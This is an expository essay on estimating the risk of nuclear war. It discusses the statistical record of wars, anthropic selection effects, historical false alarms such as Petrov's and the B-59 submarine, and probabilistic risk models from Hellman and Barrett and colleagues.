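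*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes a range of possible nuclear wars, from demonstration strikes with few casualties, through a regional war in the Middle East, to attacks on thousands of cities. None of these has happened since 1945, so Laplace's rule gives 1.2% for each. They cannot all have the same probability unless every use of a nuclear weapon leads to the largest kind of war. The rule can also give contradictory estimates. India and Pakistan have both been openly nuclear-armed since 1998. The 28 years since then without a nuclear war between them give an estimate of 1/30, or 3.3%, which is higher than the rule's estimate for nuclear war anywhere.

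One way to avoid this is to apply the rule once, to any use of nuclear weapons in war, and then estimate separately how likely a small nuclear war is to become a large one. Another reason to include small nuclear wars, according to Scouras, is that they make larger ones more likely. But the record provides no evidence about how likely a small nuclear war is to grow, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945.

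### Has war itself declined?

We have far more data on wars in general than on nuclear wars. If large wars have become rarer since 1945, there have been fewer occasions for a nuclear war to start, and we have some reason to think that more than luck has prevented one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the best-known case for a real decline in violence. According to *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, he reported reductions in every form of violence he could analyse. For war, he relied on the "Long Peace" after 1945, a phrase from the historian John Gaddis, and a "New Peace" after the Cold War. Other researchers had already found that the share of the world's population dying in battle had fallen since the Second World War. Pinker accepted that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

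Clauset tested whether the Long Peace could be due to chance in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and explained the analysis further in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). His data, from the Correlates of War project, cover 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. Each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

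Clauset started from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the statistics of war. In it, new wars begin at random at a constant average rate, one every 1.91 years. Their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x*^(−α). Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for the 51 wars with more than about 7,000 deaths. At that value, about 30% of the wars that reach any given size also reach ten times that size. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and long gaps between them are normal.

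To see how long quiet periods can last by chance, Clauset generated artificial histories in which the risk of large wars stayed the same after 1945. He kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real list. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. In the real data, 19 large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. But 62% of the artificial histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. A peace like the one after 1945 would therefore be ordinary even if the underlying danger had never changed.

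Clauset then extended the simulations to find out how long the peace would have to last to count as a statistical trend, meaning that there had been fewer large wars than in 95% of the simulated histories. If large wars kept coming at the slower post-war rate, this would take about 100 years from 2003. Having no large wars at all would shorten that by only a few decades. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information about who fought and why might need less time. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since passed his threshold for a large war many times over.

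Clauset concluded that the Long Peace may be substantially more fragile than its proponents believe. Failing to find a trend is not enough to establish this, because a test that needs another century of data would miss many real changes. Large wars were half as frequent after 1939 as before. If that drop reflects a real change, it is an important one, and his analysis could not have detected it. Clauset accepts that he cannot rule out a change, but argues that it cannot have been dramatic.

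Other researchers have found a change in much the same data. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) found that the sizes of wars changed most in 1950, at the Korean War. They estimate that the most severe quarter of wars each had at least 63,545 battle deaths before then and at least 14,943 afterwards, but they stress that both the date and the size of the change are very uncertain. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Fagan and colleagues also found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars, as well as around the 1830s and 1994.

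Spagat and colleagues argue that the Correlates of War data are biased against finding a decline in war. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the list includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and its first war involving China is in 1884, long after the Opium Wars. These gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Spagat and colleagues used a newer list, Project Mars, which has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that wars began much less often after 1950. They connect the change to the Korean War, in which each side tried and failed to conquer the other's territory and the superpowers learned to fight limited wars.

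This is better evidence for a decline than a comparison of death tolls, because the new list corrects a known fault. But earlier searches through overlapping data had already picked out 1950, which made it easier for the new analysis to find a break there. The evidence becomes stronger when Spagat and colleagues divide deaths by world population, but Clauset objects that this amounts to assuming that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. The world's population has grown so much that dividing by it will nearly always show a decline. The division makes sense for measuring one person's chance of dying in battle, but not for measuring how often huge wars occur.

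Even a real decline in conventional war would be ambiguous evidence about nuclear war. If trade, democracy or a growing dislike of war caused it, the chance of nuclear war has probably fallen too. But Scouras notes that some scholars credit nuclear weapons with preventing large conventional wars between the major powers, and that deterrence depends on the risk that any use of a nuclear weapon might escalate to a nuclear holocaust. On that account, the major powers have avoided large wars because one could end in catastrophe. A low number of wars is also less reassuring if one of them could grow much larger. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, examined wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that changes in the intensity of fighting play a fundamental role in making some of them large.

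### Catastrophes that leave no observers

All these calculations assume that people would be here to read the record whatever had happened. But nobody could look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, however high the risk had been. This distortion, which arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them, is called an observation selection effect. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that it makes people underestimate the frequency of events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe.

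Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, works through their main example. Suppose each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Out of 100 planets, 50 will have no eruption in a given period. The other 50 will have one, and people will survive on five of them. That leaves 55 planets with people, of which five, or 1 in 11, had an eruption. Survivors see eruptions in 9% of periods, although the true rate is 50%, 5.5 times as high.

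Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to set an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that would destroy a planet or permanently sterilise it. They argued that the Earth's survival for about 4.6 billion years does not show that these catastrophes are rare, because observers would find themselves on a lucky planet even if such events were common. To avoid this problem, they used the date of the Earth's formation instead.

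Suppose that catastrophes strike any region of space at random, once every τ years on average, and leave it permanently lifeless. The chance that a region is still intact after time *t* is then *e*^(−*t*/τ). If τ is one billion years, a region is about 55 times as likely to be intact 5 billion years after the Big Bang as it is after 9 billion. Most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this date with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 95% confidence that τ is at least 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is at least 1.1 billion years.

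In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent found a mistake in the first version of the argument. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet forms, so if such disasters happen at a constant rate, a planet has the same chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years whether it formed early or late. Its formation date is therefore no evidence of the rate. The argument works only for a catastrophe that would also stop new planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. For several other catastrophes, they cite the survival of the other planets and many very old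 stars.

Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledge that neither method helps with nuclear war. The date of the Earth's formation provides no evidence about a danger that began in 1945.

### How much the shadow matters for nuclear war

A nuclear war would probably leave many people alive. Scouras argues that in every credible scenario some people would survive to repopulate the Earth. The selection effect would therefore be partial, and an invented example shows how large it might be.

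Suppose that a nuclear war at any time since 1945 would have left half as many people alive today as there would otherwise be. If 1,000 Earths each had a 1% annual risk of nuclear war, about 443 would have had no nuclear war after 81 years, and 557 would have had at least one. Those 557 would together have as many people as 278 Earths without a war. So 61% of all people (443 out of 721) would live on an Earth that had had no nuclear war. With an annual risk of 0.1%, 922 Earths would have had no war and 78 would have had at least one, so the figure would be 96%.

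If I think of myself as a random person from whichever set of Earths is real, the clean record is about 1.6 times (96/61) as probable under the lower risk as under the higher one. The ratio was 2.1 when we ignored the number of observers. It falls further if fewer people survive a war, and it would be exactly 1 if nobody did, because then everyone on either set of Earths would see a clean record.

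This reasoning is a form of what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. The rival self-indication assumption also gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. The Earths with the lower risk hold 961 units of population and the others 721, a ratio of about 1.33. Multiplying 1.56 (the 1.6 before rounding) by this ratio brings the result back to 2.1. The same thing happens whatever share of people survive, so on this view the anthropic shadow disappears.

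A drawback of the self-indication assumption is that it requires us to favour theories on which there are more observers, before we have looked at any other evidence. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) calls the assumption controversial and notes that the paper's authors disagree about it. The paper discusses it because it also cancels the doomsday argument, which holds that being among the earliest humans is evidence that there will not be many more.

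We may not need the self-indication assumption to recover the original ratio. The figure of 1.6 came from pooling the people of 1,000 Earths, but we know of only one. If one history happens, and I am then a random person alive today in it, the survivors of a war that killed half of humanity would know about it. A clean record would have a probability of 44% under the higher risk and 92% under the lower one, as before. The online essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* makes the broader claim that both assumptions reject the shadow even if there is only one world.

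Thomas rejects the shadow on more general grounds. He accepts that survivors of frequent eruptions would see few of them, but denies that people who see few eruptions should infer that eruptions are frequent. In the supervolcano example, suppose that people find one eruption in eleven periods. They might be lucky survivors in a world where the chance of an eruption in each period is 50%, or they might live in a world where it is 1 in 11. The probability of having exactly one eruption and surviving it is about 72 times as high in the second world. Surviving for so long is evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that people who worry about the shadow leave it out.

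Thomas argues that a record of survival can be evidence of low risk even though we could not have observed our own extinction. In Thomas's example, Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill studies the Earth's history and finds that no eruption has ever wiped out its people. She would have been alive to discover such an eruption, so for her the record is ordinary evidence that the risk is low. Jack knows the same facts about both planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change what they conclude about how often volcanoes erupt.

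The comparison with Jill is persuasive because it is hard to say what Jack knows that would justify a different conclusion. But it assumes that Jill can reason about eruptions as she would about coin tosses, even though eruptions affect how many people exist. Thomas admits that this is one of the points philosophers are likely to dispute. Someone who thinks Jill should first imagine not knowing who she is, and only then take account of her identity, could reach a different answer.

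For nuclear war, it makes little difference who is right. Someone who begins with equal credence in annual risks of 1% and 0.1% should end with 68% credence in the lower figure if Thomas is right, or 61% if we accept the shadow in the example where half of humanity survives. The evidence against very high risks also remains strong. With an annual risk of 10%, about 1 in 5,000 Earths would have had no nuclear war since 1945, and those Earths would hold about 1 in 2,500 of the people alive. Whether we count Earths or people, finding ourselves on one of them would be very surprising.

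## False alarms and crises that stopped short of nuclear war

The number of years without nuclear war cannot show how close the world came to one, so researchers also study near misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear war but did not. They have to judge how close each one came, often from a few memoirs and interviews. Four of the best-known incidents involved quite different safeguards.

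### The submarine B-59, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American ships surrounded one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface. The crew thought they were under attack. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside was 45 to 50°C, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow by radio.

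There are two accounts of what happened next. One comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he says that Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still underwater and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the political officer and the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

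In the other account, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, published a 1997 talk in which Arkhipov described planes flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, firing their cannon and dazzling the captain, Savitsky, with searchlights. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, which kept Savitsky from getting below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

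Neither account includes the formal veto by Arkhipov that appears in many retellings. Orlov did not see the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was not on board. Arkhipov was there, but he said nothing about his own role and used the word "nuclear" only when citing a newspaper headline. Whichever account is right, little else could have stopped a launch. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the crew had custody of the torpedo, and Soviet weapons did not yet have devices that blocked unauthorised use.

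### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a large Soviet missile attack appeared on the screens of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for such attacks. The same display appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. But the satellites and radars showed no missiles, and officers called off the alert.

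In the usual account, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. A new procedure can stop people loading the wrong tape, but engineers cannot be sure they have fixed a fault they cannot reproduce.

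The most famous part of the story is also in doubt. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that the alarm woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. In his account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called to report 250 missiles, then 2,200, and called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski intended to ring the president. But Odom's notes from the time, made public in 2020, raise questions about whether this call happened, and Brzezinski may have confused two different alarms. Accounts also differ on other details. The National Security Archive has since put the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400, and reports that NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that satellite data had settled the matter after six minutes.

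In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put the digit 2 into messages that normally showed zero missiles, so they showed first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors showed no missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more false alarms but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step.

### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

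On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites indicated a missile launch from the United States, then several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, and his crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction. But they could not see a launch in the satellite picture, and Petrov reported a false alarm. He later said he did not expect an attack to come without warning or to involve only a handful of missiles. He also doubted the system, which had entered service only nine months earlier. Investigators reportedly found that its software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

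Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, called this the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Podvig thinks that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had probably already gone automatically to the General Staff, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. If they had not, the Soviet procedure still had several steps:

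1. The General Staff validates the alarm and arranges a call with the country's leader and the top defence officials.
2. If they agree, they send a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order.
3. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders decide whether to launch.

A false alarm causes no explosions, so the process should have stopped at the third step. This is a good reason to think Petrov was not the last barrier. But the evidence for the procedure comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, and nobody knows whether frightened leaders would have followed it. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, and relations with Washington were very bad. Sending the preliminary command would also have weakened a safeguard, because the command authorised a reserve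 command post to order a launch if the post detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could test whether they had met that target. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, without waiting for an explosion.

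### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian early-warning radar. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects the president to the military command. Many accounts treat this as the only time a leader has activated one in response to an alarm. Podvig doubts that it happened. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if he did use it, he could at most have sent the preliminary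 command at that stage, and no account claims that he sent it.

### From incidents to an annual risk

We can turn a record of near misses into a risk estimate by multiplying two numbers:

annual risk = serious incidents per year × chance that an incident ends in nuclear war

If one serious incident happens each decade and each has a 1 in 50 chance of ending in nuclear war, the risk of war is 0.2% a year. If the chance is 1 in 5, the risk is 2% a year. Historians can count incidents, though incompletely. They cannot observe the chance that an incident ends in nuclear war, because none has. Models that take incident rates as inputs also need some way to estimate that chance.

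The lack of any nuclear war limits how high the chance of a close call ending in one could plausibly be. *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the think tank Chatham House (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. If each had had an independent 1 in 5 chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one in all 13 cases would have been 5.5%. At 1 in 50, it would have been 77%.

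Finding more incidents would not lower the upper limit on the annual risk of nuclear war. With 13 incidents and no war, the upper limit on the chance that an incident leads to nuclear war is about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. With 52 incidents, that limit would fall to about 5.6%, but there would have been four times as many occasions for war. Spread over the 81 years since 1945, either count limits the annual risk to between 3% and 4%, about the same as counting years without a war.

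A single average chance also hides large differences between incidents. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and notes that accidents are more likely both to happen and to escalate during a crisis. Suppose that nine incidents in ten happen in calm periods and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in war, while the tenth happens in a crisis and has a 1 in 5 chance. The average is about 1 in 48, but the crisis incident accounts for 96% of the risk. The outcome of a false alarm in a calm period would then be poor evidence of what the same alarm would cause in a week like that of 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

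### Luck or control

Scott Sagan treats false alarms as "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts quickly affect each other, small failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee, and safety devices can create new dangers. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. He set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and the pilots believed that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

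Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also argues that officials preferred to blame a chip or a careless technician rather than the design of the command system.

Lewis and colleagues similarly argue from their cases that individuals, often disobeying protocol, prevented nuclear use on several occasions, and that the risk is higher than most people had thought. One of them, Benoît Pelopidas, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. He attributes this overconfidence partly to a failure to learn from the Cuban crisis.

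In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), Tertrais reaches the opposite conclusion from a longer list of 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear use. The historian Francis Gavin is also sceptical, writing in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that the Cuban crisis was arguably the last time there was a real threat of thermonuclear war.

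Both sides agree that people's judgement often stopped an incident from going further, but they disagree about whether that judgement was a safeguard or luck. If most officers in Petrov's position would have done the same, his decision was a safeguard that worked. If many would have reported the alarm as a real attack, the world was lucky that he was on duty, though later steps might still have stopped a launch. Other events, such as a blocked stairway on a submarine, were luck by any definition.

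One malfunction comes close to testing this kind of judgement. In the mid-1970s, about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that all but one recognised it as an error and ignored it. A failure rate of about 1 in 30 is reassuring, but the order was to raise readiness, not to launch, and it did not come during a crisis.

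To decide between the two readings, we would need to know how many barriers remained in each incident and whether they were independent. If three independent barriers each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a single cause, such as a leader's conviction that war has already started, can defeat all three, they could fail together as often as one time in ten.

| Incident | What failed | What stopped it | Barriers that remained |
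|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Contact with Moscow; the captain's understanding of the American signals | Arkhipov's advice and, in one account, a blocked stairway | The torpedo officer and crew |
| NORAD, 1979 | Separation between test software and live screens | Satellites and radars that showed no missiles | The president's decision |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | Satellite software | No visible launch; Petrov's judgement | Higher command posts, the leaders' decisions, the wait for explosions |
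| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Delivery of Norway's notice | Unclear | The leaders' decisions and probably the wait for explosions |

Tertrais's reading fits the 1983 and 1995 alarms fairly well, because several barriers probably remained. It fits the case of the submarine B-59 much less well, because the only barriers left were a few exhausted men who would have had to refuse or delay an order.

The same kind of check also ended alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983, when officers compared a computer's warning with other data that showed no attack. These cases are good evidence that the check works when the other data are clear, but not that the barriers behind it would have held if it had failed. Podvig adds that Soviet operators knew their warning systems were unreliable and tended to dismiss ambiguous signals. A more reliable system would produce fewer false alarms, but operators would have more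 reason to believe each one.

### Gaps and distortions in the record

Governments keep many incidents secret, so any public list is incomplete. The commanders of the four Soviet submarines kept the B-59 story quiet for decades, and their report of December 1962 left it out. A third American false alarm from 1980, on 28 May, became public only when officials declassified a memo from Brown to Carter, and the details of the alarm remain secret. There is almost no documentary evidence about Soviet accidents, although Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious ones are known. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, but warn against taking this as a sign of safety.

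The political scientist Andrew Bennett suggests that a better list of close calls could help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk, since the true number of close calls is presumably higher. Such a list would give a lower bound on the number of incidents, but a lower bound on the risk also requires a minimum chance that an incident leads to war, which the list does not provide.

Secrecy makes incidents look rarer than they were, but retelling can make them look more dangerous. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* (2002), the director of the National Security Archive offers the "sound bite" that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". That is easier to remember than two conflicting accounts of what each person said on the submarine. Officials, by contrast, have an incentive to make incidents look minor. After the alarm of November 1979, the New York Times' sources said the alarm had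 not seemed urgent enough to notify senior officials.

Lists of incidents also copy from each other. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* follows Scott Sagan's book wherever sources disagree. This is sensible, but it means the list and the book are not independent sources for those details.

### How near misses change behaviour

The decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people can become less careful after a near miss, so the risk of disaster does not necessarily fall over time. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people to evaluate the manager of a space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped failure by luck almost as highly as one whose mission had succeeded, and well above one whose mission had failed, although all three had made the same decisions.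 In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who learned that rovers had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to take the risk, although the stated odds of damage were the same.

Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague later found, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People took more risk when they saw it as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. These studies were about hurricanes and oil drilling, so they are only indirect evidence of how generals and presidents respond to near misses.

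Governments have responded to nuclear near misses with both new precautions and complacency. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis, and Norway changed how it announced its launches after one of its rockets set off a Russian alert in 1995. NORAD did not launch fighters during the June 1980 false alarm, which suggests that it had learned something from the one in November 1979. But the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence", and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

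### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for several days. Bunn describes the fighting as the first large-scale aerial combat and exchange of missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states, and says the strikes were the deepest in South Asia for 50 years. Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the organisation that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported that explosions there increased American fears that the conflict could turn nuclear.

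Pakistani media then reported that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that decides on the use of nuclear weapons. The defence minister denied that any meeting took place. The senior military officers of both countries later said that neither side had considered using nuclear weapons.

Public evidence therefore shows that there were strikes near a sensitive nuclear headquarters and that American officials were worried, but not that either government prepared to use a nuclear weapon. The two officers may well be right, although both had reasons to reassure people. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack on Nur Khan as more dangerous than India intended. He warned both countries against concluding that they can fight without the conflict going nuclear. Dillon and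 Tinsley's experiments suggest that people tend to draw that lesson.

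## Models that split the path to war into steps

A list of near misses does not show how likely a near miss is to end in nuclear war. Engineers have the same difficulty with reactors that have never melted down and aircraft that have never crashed, and they use probabilistic risk assessment to deal with it. They divide the path to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. There may be good evidence about the early steps, or about similar steps elsewhere, even if nobody has seen the whole sequence.

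Hellman explains the method with the Concorde crash of July 2000. A tyre burst on runway debris, a fuel tank ruptured, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Before the crash, Concorde tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Analysts could have estimated the probabilities of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft. Hellman thinks such an analysis might well have led to the Concorde being grounded before the crash. This is easier to say now that we know which sequence to examine. In 2000, analysts would also have had to consider cracked wings, pieces of rudder lost in flight and 152 known problems with the engines.

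### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forwards, with a branch wherever things could go more than one way. Each probability is conditional on the branches before it. Here is a small tree with invented numbers:

1. Warning sensors give a serious false alarm twice a year.
2. A check against a second set of sensors fails to expose the alarm 5% of the time.
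3. If the check fails, officers report a real attack to their leaders 10% of the time.
4. If the officers report an attack, the leaders order a launch 10% of the time.

Multiplying along the branch gives 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 mistaken launches a year, or an annual risk of about 0.1%.

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. It could supply the 5% in the second step. Suppose the check fails if the radar is out of service, which happens 3% of the time, or if its operators misread the screen, which happens 2% of the time. Engineers join these causes with an OR gate. If the causes are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 5%. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply, so two radars that were each out of service 3%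 of the time would both be out 0.09% of the time.

These calculations can go badly wrong when two steps share a cause. Suppose there is a crisis 10% of the time. In a crisis, officers who see an unexposed alarm report it as real 55% of the time, and in calm periods they do so 5% of the time. The average is still 10%. Suppose the same figures apply to the leaders' decision to launch. An analyst who multiplied the two averages would still get 0.01 for both steps together, but the correct figure is

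0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325

The annual risk is therefore about 0.33% instead of 0.1%, and 93% of it comes from crises. An analyst can avoid the error by making "crisis or calm" the first branch of the tree, but only after noticing that the steps share a cause.

### Hellman's estimate for a crisis over Cuba

In 2008 Hellman applied the method to a single path, a crisis over Cuba that grows into a full-scale nuclear war. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, lists four steps, which give this formula:

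annual risk = initiating events per year × chance that an event causes a major crisis × chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war

*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives his figures for the first three steps. The value for the fourth follows from his published range.

| Step | Hellman's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | 6% a year | Three in 50 years: American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a planned missile defence system in eastern Europe |
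| Event causes a major crisis | 33% | One of the three, in 1962 |
| Crisis leads to nuclear use | 10 to 50% | Judgement, based largely on the events of 1962 |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10 to 50% | Implied by the published range |

The lowest values give 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02% a year, and the highest give 0.5% a year. Over a century, the risk is between 2% and 39%. Hellman compares the annual risk to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a 0.0001% chance of catastrophic failure a year.

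The first two inputs multiply to give only the rate of crises, because the number of initiating events cancels out. Three events in 50 years, one of which caused a crisis, make one crisis in 50 years. If a historian found three more events that had not caused a crisis, the rate of events would double and the share that cause a crisis would halve. The estimate therefore depends on a single crisis and two judgements about what could have followed it. The highest figure in the range is 25 times the lowest, and all of that spread comes from the two judgements.

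Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it covers only one path to war. This is true only if his figures for that path are not too high. If a crisis like the one in 1962 had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear use, the path would contribute only 0.002% to 0.01% a year. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, but he could not check that estimate either.

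Steps that depend on one person's decision are especially hard to quantify. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order because he feared it would start a fight with Russian troops at Pristina airport. Hellman suggests 50% as a rough first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed to take the risk, since one of the two generals thought it worth taking. Even if we treat the generals as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for one case out of two runs from about 1% to 99%.

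Hellman has since estimated the risk from all paths at about 1% a year, to the nearest power of ten. As the National Academies committee describes it, he starts with extreme upper and lower limits. A risk of 1% a day is clearly too high, since we would have only a 2.6% chance of getting through a year, and he considers one in a million a year clearly too low. He then moves each limit inwards, a factor of ten at a time, until he can no longer easily rule out what remains. The committee thought the approach deserved more study, but noted that it is not a probabilistic risk assessment and that nobody has tested it widely.

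Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk of nuclear war to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine and once a year during the war. With a six-shot revolver, the risk rises from about 1% to 17% a year. If 17% was right, there was a 58% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next three years, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against his figure.

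### False alarms between the United States and Russia

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled a different path, inadvertent war, in much more detail. In such a war, one country's leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack.

Barrett and colleagues based their fault tree on the American procedure for handling alarms and assumed that Russia's is similar. When one type of sensor shows signs of an attack, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second type seems to confirm it, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who decides whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues assumed that in calm periods both satellites and radar would have to indicate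 an attack before leaders considered launching. In a crisis, they assumed, one of them could be enough, so an alarm from one type of sensor could reach the president if officers had not resolved it in time.

They took the number of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983, which list between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year. There were no second-level conferences in four of those seven years and two in each of the other three. They took the chance of a US–Russian crisis from Hellman's work, with 2% a year as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum. They assumed a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. They also included the possibility that a terrorist nuclear explosion would look like an attack by the other country, using a survey of security experts.

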